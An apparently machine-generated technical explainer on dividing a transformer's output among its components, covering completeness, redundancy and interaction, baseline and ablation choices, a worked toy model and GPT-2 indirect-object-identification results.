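# Dividing responsibility for a model's output among its components: completeness and double counting

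## What it means to divide an output among components

Component attribution is the branch of interpretability research concerned with how much each internal part of a neural network contributed to its output. A component is any part of the model that a researcher can change separately from the rest, such as an attention head, a neuron, a learned feature or a slice of the weights. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) places component attribution beside feature attribution, which divides a prediction among pieces of the input, and data attribution, which divides it among training examples. The paper argues that all three rely on the same few techniques. Much of the theory comes from work on inputs such as pixels and words, and some comes from economics, where it was used to divide the cost of a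 shared project.

The person who wants such a division is often an auditor who has to decide which parts of a model to blame for an answer it should not have given, and perhaps which to edit. This is hard because the components' contributions can overlap. If either of two components was enough to produce the answer, or if neither was enough alone, there is no obvious fact about how much credit belongs to each, and sensible measurements can count the same credit twice or miss it altogether.

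### The running sum inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer usually has two parts, attention and an MLP. Attention consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from some token positions to others. The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately.

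Each of these parts adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The heads within a layer work independently and their outputs add together, so one can treat each head as a separate contributor. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes its token a more probable continuation.

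The output is easy to divide because the final vector is a sum and the last step is close to linear (a normalization step rescales the vector first). A logit therefore splits into the amounts that each component contributed to it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, includes this split. Reward models output a single rating instead of a next token, and the contributions plus a constant should match the model's own rating to floating-point precision. The library's tests check that they do.

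The shares add up to the output without double counting, but they record only what each component writes directly to the output. A component that acts by changing what a later component computes gets no credit for that effect, however much the answer depends on it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) lists this limitation first. The shares add up because of how transformers are built, and they would still add up if the computation that determined the answer had happened in earlier components.

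### Scores, interventions and baselines

To find out what depends on a component, a researcher has to change it and measure the effect on a score Y, a single number that represents the model's behavior. For example, GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, tends to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A natural score here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this logit difference more than the alternatives because it is mostly linear in the residual stream and cancels out anything that raises both logits equally, such as machinery for recognizing that some name comes next.

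An intervention means running the model, replacing one component's output with another value, recomputing everything after it, and measuring the new Y. The replacement value, called the baseline, defines what it means for the component to be absent. It might be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on one other prompt.

An attribution explains the difference between two states of the model, not an output by itself. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to how people assign blame in general, which is by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, find that every method of this type needs a reference point, whether or not its users mention one.

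The reference point changes the answer a good deal. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts will locate components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not those that recognize a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, since these do the same thing on both prompts. They matter for the output "Germany", but not for the difference between "Germany" and "America".

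The quantity to divide is the total change in the output, which is Y with every component at its actual value minus Y with every component at baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) show in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that dropping the baseline and requiring the shares to add up to the output itself leads to a contradiction. For example, if a model outputs 5 whatever it receives, no input makes any difference, so every share should be zero, but the shares would also have to sum to 5.

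### Two properties with one name

Interpretability researchers use the word "completeness" for two quite different properties, and anyone who moves between papers will trip over this sooner or later.

In the attribution literature, a scheme is complete if

sum of the shares = Y(all components actual) − Y(all components at baseline).

Sundararajan and colleagues state completeness for input features, and the same equation works for components. The property is called efficiency in work on sharing costs and gains, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) records, and local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), where a constant term replaces the baseline output. Below, "completeness" without a qualifier means this equation.

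Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the accounting is somewhat comprehensive, and think it clearly desirable where the number itself matters, as when a model estimates an insurance premium. But it is a weak guarantee, because a scheme that picked one component at random and gave it the entire change would be complete. Completeness also seems unnecessary for some purposes. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a method to learn the order in which components should be added back to preserve a behavior. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change that order, so they don't have to sum to a particular total. The method still leads the circuit-localization track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. An auditor who only needs a ranking can do without completeness, but stating that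 a head accounts for 30% of an effect requires it, because the percentage is a share of a total.

The other property, circuit completeness, comes from the literature on circuits. A circuit is a subset of components that researchers hold responsible for a behavior, and it is complete if it includes every component that matters. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the property with a thought experiment. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and succeeds if either one does. A researcher who finds one of them can reproduce the behavior perfectly while missing half the mechanism. The paper's test removes a subset K of the proposed circuit from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their scores, which should stay close for every choice of K. In the thought experiment, the scores differ when K is the entire circuit that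 the researcher found, because removing it leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, while the full model still succeeds using the other one.

The number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so nobody can run this test in full on a large circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows later work in using a version that takes less compute, which removes the whole circuit from the model and measures how far performance falls.

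Neither property implies the other. If a scheme gave all the credit to one of two redundant heads, its shares would sum correctly, but the list of heads with nonzero shares would omit one that the model uses. A list could also name every relevant component but give them scores that sum to twice the total change.

### Three ways for contributions to overlap

If each component added a fixed amount to Y, removing a component would change Y by the same amount as restoring it, in the opposite direction, and the components' amounts would sum to the total change. Chen and colleagues call this arrangement an ADDER gate. The residual stream is additive in this way, but the components that read from it respond nonlinearly, and their inputs include what earlier components wrote.

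In an OR pattern, either of two components is enough to produce the effect. If a researcher removes one by setting it to baseline while everything else runs as usual, the other still produces the effect and the score doesn't change. Removing each component in turn therefore gives both a share of zero, even though they produced the effect between them. If the researcher instead starts with everything at baseline and restores one component to its actual value, the whole effect returns. The same happens with the other component, so the two shares sum to twice the effect. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) discusses this under the philosophers' term overdetermination and argues that interpretability methods that change one thing at a time will systematically miss such causes.

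An AND pattern, where both components are necessary, reverses these errors. Removing either one destroys the whole effect, so each gets full credit and the credits sum to twice the effect. Restoring only one has no effect, so each gets zero credit. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that a circuit containing only one of two jointly necessary connections still passes the less compute-intensive test of completeness, even though it is incomplete, because removing that connection is enough to break the behavior.

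The remaining pattern is a chain, in which one component acts through another. Suppose an early head affects the answer only through a later head. Removing either head eliminates the full effect, so adding the two measurements counts it twice. Measuring only what each head writes directly to the output avoids the double counting but gives the early head no credit.

Following a chain of dependence link by link can also be misleading. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been fine without it. Likewise, a component in a network can strongly affect its neighbor, and the neighbor can strongly affect the output, while changing the first component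 leaves the output unchanged.

Clean chains are probably uncommon in transformers. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the residual stream carries information around every component as well as into it. An early head may therefore act partly through a later head and partly around it. Overwriting whole components will not separate these routes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend path patching for that purpose, which changes only what one component sends to one chosen recipient.

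### A toy model and a real one

A toy model with a handful of components contains all of these patterns and is small enough to check by hand. Its score is

Y = min(4, A + B) + 3·C·D + E

where min(4, A + B) means A + B or 4, whichever is smaller. The baseline sets every component to zero, which makes Y zero as well. On the prompt that interests the auditor, A = 6, B = 4, C = 1, D = 1 and E = 2.2, so Y = 4 + 3 + 2.2 = 9.2. That is the total change to divide.

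A and B are redundant because either one alone reaches the ceiling of 4, and A exceeds it. C and D are jointly necessary because their product is zero if either is zero. E adds its 2.2 regardless of the others. Two more components, U and V, are upstream and don't write to Y directly. U drives C and E, so both fall to zero when U is at baseline. V drives A, B and D in the same way. The model gives its unwanted answer whenever Y is above 5.

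The real case is the sentence about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues named the task indirect object identification: given two names, one of which appears again as the giver, predict the other one. GPT-2 small is good at it. Over 100,000 such sentences it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted the 26 into seven classes, of which four matter most here:

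- Name-mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to, normally "Mary", into the output.
- S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) steer the name-movers away from the repeated name. They do this by writing into the query that determines where a name-mover looks, so their influence runs through a chain.
- Negative name-mover heads write against the name they attend to and lower the score. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the model's bets. Their shares ought to be negative, which means the positive shares of a complete scheme can sum to more than the total change.
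- Backup name-mover heads do little of this copying until someone removes the regular name-movers, and then they take over, an instance of what researchers call self-repair. The class is a loose one: of its eight heads, only four closely resemble name-movers.

This circuit is not complete by Wang and colleagues' own test. It achieves 87% of the model's score when run by itself, and it passed the test when they removed random subsets or entire classes of heads. But a greedy search for damaging subsets found some whose removal left the circuit's and the model's scores as much as 3.09 apart. The intact model scores 3.56 on this task.

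Vaidvanathan and colleagues consider this small model's circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, largely because Wang and colleagues, in their 2022 study, found it by hand and knocked out heads in groups, a practice that has since become rare. The task is still part of the benchmark that Arora and colleagues use on four models, the largest of which is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It is much less clear whether heads in larger models have such tidy roles. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found heads that directly affect the answer without attending to either name.

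Schemes for dividing credit fall into three families. Ablation-based schemes remove or restore components, usually one at a time, and take the resulting change in the score as the component's share. Shapley-based schemes consider every order in which the components could be added to the baseline and give each component its average contribution to the score when added. Path-based schemes move the model gradually from baseline to actual values and use gradients to credit each component with its part of the change in the score at every step.

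## Choosing the score, the baseline and the list of components

All three families of schemes divide the total change in Y. Before using one, the analyst has to choose which number to use as Y, which values count as "absent", and which parts of the model to list separately. The scheme doesn't determine these choices, and any of them can change which component is held responsible.

### The score

The logit difference, the probability of an answer, the loss and accuracy can all serve as Y. The conversions between them are nonlinear, unlike the conversion from miles to kilometers, so switching from one to another creates interactions between components.

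A language model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates every logit and divides each result by their sum. If only two answers are possible, the probability of the first is 1/(1 + e^(−Y)), where Y is the logit difference. Suppose two components each add 2 to Y, regardless of what the other does. If Y is the score, the division is unambiguous, and each component gets 2.

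If the score is probability and Y starts at −4, the first answer has a probability of 1.8%. Either component alone raises this to 11.9%, a gain of about 10 percentage points, but both together raise it to 50%, a gain of 48. This is 28 points more than the sum of their separate gains, so the two look like an AND pair. If Y starts at 0, either component alone raises the probability from 50% to 88%, and both together raise it only to 98%, so the same two components look redundant. The softmax produces both effects. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with a component that adds 2 to a logit, which can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40 depending on where the model started.

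Using probability as the score can also hide a component completely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) looked for the negative name-mover heads in GPT-2 small by restoring components on altered prompts. On one set of these prompts, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a head that works against that name could lower the score by at most 0.03. On prompts with three unrelated names, probability detected neither of the negative heads, but the logit difference detected both.

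Accuracy, like any yes-or-no score, discards partial effects. In the toy model, let the score be 1 if the unwanted answer appears (Y above 5) and 0 if it doesn't. Removing any one of A to E leaves Y at 6.2 or higher, and restoring any one of them from the baseline brings Y to 4 at most. All ten measured effects on the score are therefore 0, although the total change is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda would reserve accuracy for confirming an already proposed circuit, where it matters whether the model gets the question right.

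Loss measures the distance between the model's predictions and a target, which can be either the correct answer or the intact model's own prediction. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use the intact model's prediction and compare against it with KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They imagine a model that computes a good answer and then adds noise, which changes its predictions without making them better or worse on average. A loss based on correct answers would count the noisy step as irrelevant, even though it is part of how the model produces its predictions.

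The model's own prediction seems the better target for an auditor, who wants to explain an answer the model gave. But KL divergence is zero for the intact model and can only go up, so it doesn't distinguish a component that produced the unwanted answer from one that held it back.

The logit difference avoids most of these problems, but it can look better when a change merely damages the model. On an altered prompt the model usually favors the wrong answer, so damage lowers that answer's logit and increases the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) also use the logit difference in *MIB*, which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but they acknowledge that no choice is perfect because the metric helps define the task.

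### Five ways to make a component absent

A transformer has no value that means "this component is missing", as *Through the Looking Glass* points out, so an ablation has to write something in its place. Researchers use five main replacements:

- Zero ablation writes zeros. It needs no data and anyone can repeat it exactly. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which relies on it for its main experiments, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model.
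- Mean ablation writes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps the constant part, which zero ablation also removes. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly and errors count by their square. Otherwise it can be arbitrarily bad.
- Resample ablation copies the component's output from another prompt, picked at random. The model really does produce such values, but they carry information about the wrong prompt.
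- Counterfactual-prompt ablation copies the output from a matched prompt that differs only in the detail under study, which gives the researcher the most control over what the comparison is about.
- Optimal ablation writes the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

The choice of match determines what the test can detect, as with the Merkel and Biden prompts, and for many behaviors a good match is hard to find. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts everything after it by one position, so copying vectors position by position from the second prompt into the first puts the vector for "a" where the first prompt has "city".

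A component's score therefore depends on the prompt and its counterfactual as well as on the component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the score as a random variable that depends on both prompts. They computed exact scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task and found that the scores varied widely between prompts drawn from the same distribution.

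### Optimal ablation and the size of the disagreement

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation in 2024 to measure how well a model could have done on a task without a given component. They argue that replacing a component's output can hurt the model in two ways, and that only the first, deletion, reflects the component's importance. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts information that is false or inconsistent with what the other components carry.

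Their example is a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. If the component's information were removed and the model responded sensibly, it would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead outputs its value for the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of one, and the loss is infinite.

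To keep spoofing small, optimal ablation picks the constant a* that minimizes the average loss between the ablated and the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimizes E[ L(model with the component set to a, intact model) ]

Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the constant a* approximately. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can produce a lower average loss than a*, because the average loss of a random replacement is an average over the constants it draws from, which can't be lower than the loss of the best constant. This guarantee doesn't cover counterfactual prompts, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original and so can leak information about it.

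Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, ablating one component at a time on the Mary-and-John task.

| Replacement | Average rise in loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual prompts | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this method's, median component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 | 17.7% |
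| Counterfactual prompt | 0.0296 | 1 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 | 100% |

For the median component, the damage measured by zero ablation is nine times that measured by optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. Zero ablation also ranks the components differently, and its ranking correlates at only 0.590 with the one from counterfactual-prompt ablation. Counterfactual and optimal ablation give nearly the same result for the median component but differ eightfold on average, so a minority of components must account for most of that gap.

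Optimal ablation is less obviously the right baseline for dividing credit. Each constant is the least harmful value for one component while everything else runs as usual. The constants may not remain harmless when all the components are at baseline together, which is the state that a complete division starts from. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) instead fits the constants jointly for everything outside a circuit, then checks whether the circuit reproduces the full model's errors as well as its correct answers. The fitted constants helped some circuits for completing Python docstrings, but large gaps remained on the Mary-and-John task.

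Zero is not always a bad choice. It would be a neutral value in a model that had trained with components randomly switched off, though Li and Janson expect such training to spread the same computation over more components, which makes credit harder to assign. In ordinary models, zero and mean ablation often agree about the components that matter most:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, knocking out the five most important heads for grade-school math problems lowered performance on them by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, according to *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026).
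- *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small on factual recall. The first layer's MLP ranked first whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a value from another prompt.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers an explanation. In five of its seven model families, including Llama and Mistral, the average activation is close to zero, so replacing activations with zero is almost the same as replacing them with the mean, and the effects correlate at 0.988 or more. GPT-2's average activations are often well away from zero, and the correlation there is 0.541. Gemma is in between, at 0.766. The test used a single mean for all units, so it is weaker evidence about means computed separately for each component.

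The baseline matters more when a researcher ablates most of the model and keeps only a few components. *Through the Looking Glass* found that removing the components it had identified had a similar effect, within seven points, under zero, mean and resample ablation. When it kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampled values. Zeros look better here partly because they also delete the components that work against the answer.

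The choice of baseline also affects automated searches for circuits. With the same threshold, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) found a docstring circuit with 98 connections using values from altered prompts and one with 177 using zeros. The larger circuit reproduced the model's behavior less well. Arora and colleagues report that gradient-based methods that do well with counterfactual prompts do much less well under zero ablation, so a method's ranking with one baseline may not hold with another.

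The choice of baseline can change the result for a single attention head. In May 2026 an individual researcher posted results on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The score was the activation of a learned feature that responds when a word or phrase repeats. Setting one head to zero cut this activation by 57%, which on its own would suggest that the head drives the feature. Setting the same head to its mean raised the activation by 7%, and no head in the layer changed it by more than about 14% under this baseline. The finding held for one feature and the researcher did not try resampling, so it would be rash to generalize from it.

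### When one component is always on

The toy model has a simpler version of this problem. Suppose B equals 4 on every prompt, not only on the one under audit, so its mean is 4. If we use that mean as B's baseline and zero as the baseline for the other components, Y at baseline is min(4, 0 + 4) = 4, and the total change falls from 9.2 to 5.2.

A and B now get nothing under all three families of schemes. B has the same value in both states, so it can't explain a difference between them. A changes from 0 to 6, but B has already reached the ceiling, so A's change has no effect. The whole 5.2 goes to C, D and E.

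Either baseline can be right, depending on the question. The mean baseline suits an auditor who wants to know why this prompt produced the unwanted answer when others don't, since B was on for the others too and is therefore irrelevant. If the question is where the model's score of 9.2 comes from, it would be strange to leave out B, which can supply 4 of it. Zero is then the better baseline, at least in a toy model where zero means "off".

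### Splitting and merging components

Analysts have to choose how to divide a model into components. Li and Janson note that many graphs describe the same computation equally well, including one that treats every addition as a separate node. GPT-2 small has 156 components if one counts attention heads and MLPs, but 32,491 if one counts the connections between them. The shorter list is also uneven, because it divides each layer's attention into twelve heads but treats the MLP as a single component.

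The level matters for tests as well as for rankings. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran each circuit in two ways, keeping either only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected. The looser version overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

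The next table gives the toy model's shares under the Shapley value (a later section derives the numbers). In every row, the baseline is zero and the shares sum to 9.2.

| List of components | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| E split into halves of 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 + 1.1 |
| A split into halves of 3 | 1.17 + 1.17 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
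| {A, B}, {C, D}, E | 4 together | | 3 together | | 2.2 |

E has the largest share in the original list. Splitting it in two puts both halves at the bottom of the ranking, although the model's computation is unchanged. An auditor who investigates only the top-ranked component would examine E under the original list but neither half of it after the split. Completeness doesn't rule out either list, because the shares add up to the required total in both.

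Splitting A into halves raises its total share from 2 to 2.33 and lowers B's share from 2 to 1.67. B loses credit because A, which it interacts with, is now described in more detail. E interacts with no other component, so splitting it doesn't change the other shares.

So to find a group's share, one generally has to treat the group as a single component and compute again, because the members' shares may not add up to it. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) does this with groups of input features, always replacing all the members of a group together.

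The methods agree when components are grouped so that nothing interacts across groups. For example, {A, B} contributes 4, {C, D} contributes 3 and E contributes 2.2 whether the auditor removes them, restores them, averages over orders or follows a path. Sivill and Flach (2023) prove in *Shapley Sets* that if groups don't interact, the Shapley value gives each group exactly the value it has alone, and they propose reporting only such groups. In their example, X1 + 2·X2·X3 with every variable going from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each variable 1, although changing X2 or X3 affects the output twice as much as changing X1. Their method gives 1 to X1 and 2 to the pair {X2, X3}.

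Once A and B are merged, the auditor no longer learns anything about A as opposed to B, which matters if only one of them can be edited. In a real transformer, the groups might also become too large to be useful. The final normalization step alone makes each component's effect depend somewhat on all the others, so a strict test would probably merge everything into one group whose share is the total change. Sivill and Flach's algorithm merges variables only when their interaction exceeds a threshold, which the auditor also has to choose.

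Whether groups interact also depends on the score. With the yes-or-no score from earlier, the unwanted answer appears whenever any two of {A, B}, {C, D} and E are present, since even the weakest pair gives 3 + 2.2 = 5.2. The three are then interchangeable, so the Shapley value gives each one third. When the score is Y itself, their shares are 43%, 33% and 24%.

### What to write down

An auditor should record the score's exact formula, including which tokens it compares and at which position, and the prompts used in any average. If the score is a difference between two logits, the auditor should also record both logits.

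A paper should state more about its baseline than the type of ablation. For mean ablation, it should give the set of prompts used to compute the mean. For counterfactual ablation, it should give the matched prompts, and for optimal ablation, it should say whether the constants were fitted separately or together. It should also report the value of Y at baseline, because readers can't check that the shares add up without it. Repeating the analysis with a second baseline takes little extra compute for removal tests, and a component that keeps its share under both baselines can be held responsible with more confidence.

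Researchers should record how detailed the list of components is, how any components are grouped, and why. Preferably, they should make these choices before anyone has seen the shares. They should also record which parts of the model are not listed and what those parts were doing during the test. For the toy model, the entry might read: "Five components, A to E, all zero at baseline, where Y = 0. U and V are not listed because they act only through these five."

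## Scores from removing or restoring one component

The most direct way to score a component is to change it on its own and measure how far Y moves. An analyst can start from the intact model and take the component away, or start from the baseline and put it back. Let Y(S) be the score when the components in a set S have their actual values and all the others are at baseline, and let N be the full list. Then

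removal effect of i = Y(N) − Y(N without i)

restoration effect of i = Y({i}) − Y(∅)

where Y(∅) is the score with everything at baseline. Heimersheim and Nanda treat removal as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient to bring the behavior back. Neither implies the other.

Removing a component is much more common than restoring one. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which classifies methods for scoring input features, lists six that remove features individually and only one that adds them individually. Most methods for finding circuits also use removal.

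Both scores sensibly give zero to a component that never affects Y and equal values to two interchangeable components. If Y is the sum of two quantities, a component's score for Y is the sum of its scores for those quantities. However, neither score satisfies completeness.

### Why the effects don't sum to the total change

The toy model, Y = min(4, A + B) + 3·C·D + E, gives these results on the prompt under audit:

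| Component | Y without it | Removal effect | Y with it alone | Restoration effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 9.2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 7.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Sum | | 8.2 | | 10.2 |

The removal effects sum to 8.2, which is close to the total change of 9.2 only because two large errors nearly cancel. The removal effects omit the 4 that A and B produce between them and count the 3 from C and D twice. The restoration effects do the opposite, counting the 4 twice and omitting the 3.

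If the coefficient on C·D were 4 instead of 3, the errors would cancel and both sums would equal the total change of 10.2, even though A and B would score zero on one measure and C and D would score zero on the other. So an analyst can't conclude that the components act independently just because their removal effects add up to the total change.

The order of components in a transformer further complicates these scores. A restored component takes its value from a run in which everything before it was intact. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the combination into the answer. Removing the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the behavior. Only the neuron can restore it alone, because its saved value already reflects the other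 three. Restoration effects would therefore credit the neuron with the whole behavior, while removal effects would count the same behavior four times.

### The interaction inside a removal effect

Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an exact expression for the gap between the two scores. They define the interaction between a component M and the rest of the model as

INT(M) = Y(all actual) − Y(only M actual) − Y(all but M actual) + Y(baseline)

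Subtracting the restoration effect from the removal effect leaves exactly these four terms, so

removal effect = restoration effect + INT

For A, the interaction is 9.2 − 4 − 9.2 + 0 = −4, so the restoration effect is 4 but the removal effect is 0. For C, it is 9.2 − 0 − 6.2 + 0 = 3, so the restoration effect is 0 but the removal effect is 3. For E, it is zero. A negative interaction means M adds less when the rest of the model is running than it does alone, and a positive one means it adds more.

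The vocabulary comes from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the treatment is the switch from the altered prompt to the original, and the intermediate variable is the component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the removal effect the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect the pure indirect effect. However, Judea Pearl originally used "natural indirect effect" for what they call the pure indirect effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the clash with the names "total" and "pure" natural indirect effect. The same four-term interaction appears in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, which builds on earlier work by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele.

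The interaction can account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient recovers.

One can make the account complete by listing the interaction separately:

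total change = restoration effect of M + effect of everything except M + INT

For C, this gives 0 + 6.2 + 3 = 9.2. But the equation divides the total into a share for one component, a share for the rest of the model, and a remainder that belongs to neither. Applying it to A, B, C, D and E in turn gives five different three-part splits of 9.2, none of which divides the total among all five components.

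Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what makes the interaction large. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between baseline and actual values, and δ_B the change in what flows around M, including the output of other heads in the same layer. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of Y with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region that the two changes span. Then

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

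and its size is at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. If Y responds linearly to the stream, the interaction is zero however large the changes are. In the toy model, the second derivative of 3·C·D with respect to C and D is 3 everywhere and both change by 1, so the formula gives 3, as before. It doesn't apply to A and B, because min(4, A + B) has a corner where the derivative jumps, but the four-term definition still does. Softmax, normalization and the usual activation functions in language models are smooth enough for the formula to hold.

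### How far the two rankings diverge

The formula predicts that removal and restoration will agree when the two prompts are nearly the same, because both changes are then small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by scoring every attention head both ways and correlating the rankings. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the altered prompt only switches one word between singular and plural. On the Mary-and-John task, it was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on a task about years, in which the model completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later.

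The two measures agreed less in some larger models. The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the Mary-and-John task with three unrelated names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on the year task. Correlations this low mean that a head's rank by one measure barely predicts its rank by the other.

Choosing very similar prompts hides some of the components the researcher wants to find. For example, swapping the names still leaves one name repeated in the sentence, so heads that detect repetition do much the same thing on both prompts. Under that swap, none of the circuit's four induction heads (heads that continue patterns seen earlier in the text) ranks in the top 26 when heads are scored by removal. If the other prompt has three unrelated names instead, one of the four ranks second.

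The disagreement also varies with the heads' roles. The next table sums the average effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report for the 26 circuit heads, using three unrelated names as the baseline.

| Class of heads | Number | Sum of removal effects | Sum of restoration effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-movers | 3 | 0.20 | 4.48 |
| Backup name-movers | 8 | 0.45 | 1.07 |
| Negative name-movers | 2 | −2.08 | −2.46 |
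| S-inhibition | 4 | 3.67 | 0.56 |
| Repetition-detecting (duplicate-token, induction, previous-token) | 9 | 3.42 | −0.13 |
| All 26 | 26 | 5.66 | 3.51 |

Judged by removal, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that detect repetition appear to produce the answer, while the name-movers appear hardly to matter. Restoration gives nearly the opposite result. The S-inhibition heads act by steering the name-movers, so restoring them has little effect when the rest of the model is at baseline. Restoring the name-movers can raise the score without that help, but removing one of them from the intact model lowers the score only a little.

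One name-mover, head 6 in layer 9, has the second-highest restoration effect of all 144 heads, at 1.09, but the third-lowest removal effect, at −0.47. The negative value means that removing the head from the intact model improves the score. All these effects are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the restoration effect varies between pairs by more than its average size.

The same divergence occurs in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports that removing one head has by far its largest effect in the first layer, about five times that of any other head in any layer, but restoring that head works best in a different layer. For two other heads, both measures peak in the same late layers.

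This problem may not show up in benchmarks. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers already know the resulting model's mechanism. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such models from a collection used to test circuit-finding methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was zero to within 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, so different components' effects mostly add up. A method that performs well on these models has therefore had little testing on interactions of the kind found in GPT-2.

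### From single components to groups

Researchers usually score components one at a time and then remove a whole group. Let R(S) be the drop in Y when every component in S goes to baseline at once. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

R(S) = sum of the removal effects in S + sum of x(T) over every subset T of S with two or more members

where x(T) is the cross-interaction, the part of the joint effect of T that its smaller subsets don't account for. For a pair, x(i, j) = R({i, j}) − R({i}) − R({j}). For larger sets, one adds and subtracts the effects of all the subsets in alternation.

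In the toy model, removing A and B together lowers the output by 4, but removing either alone has no effect, so their cross-interaction is +4. For C and D it is 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. All other cross-interactions are zero, so the total is 8.2 + 4 − 3 = 9.2. These signs are the opposite of those for INT, which was −4 for A and +3 for C. A adds less when B is present, so its INT is negative. Equivalently, A matters more once B is removed, so the cross-interaction is positive.

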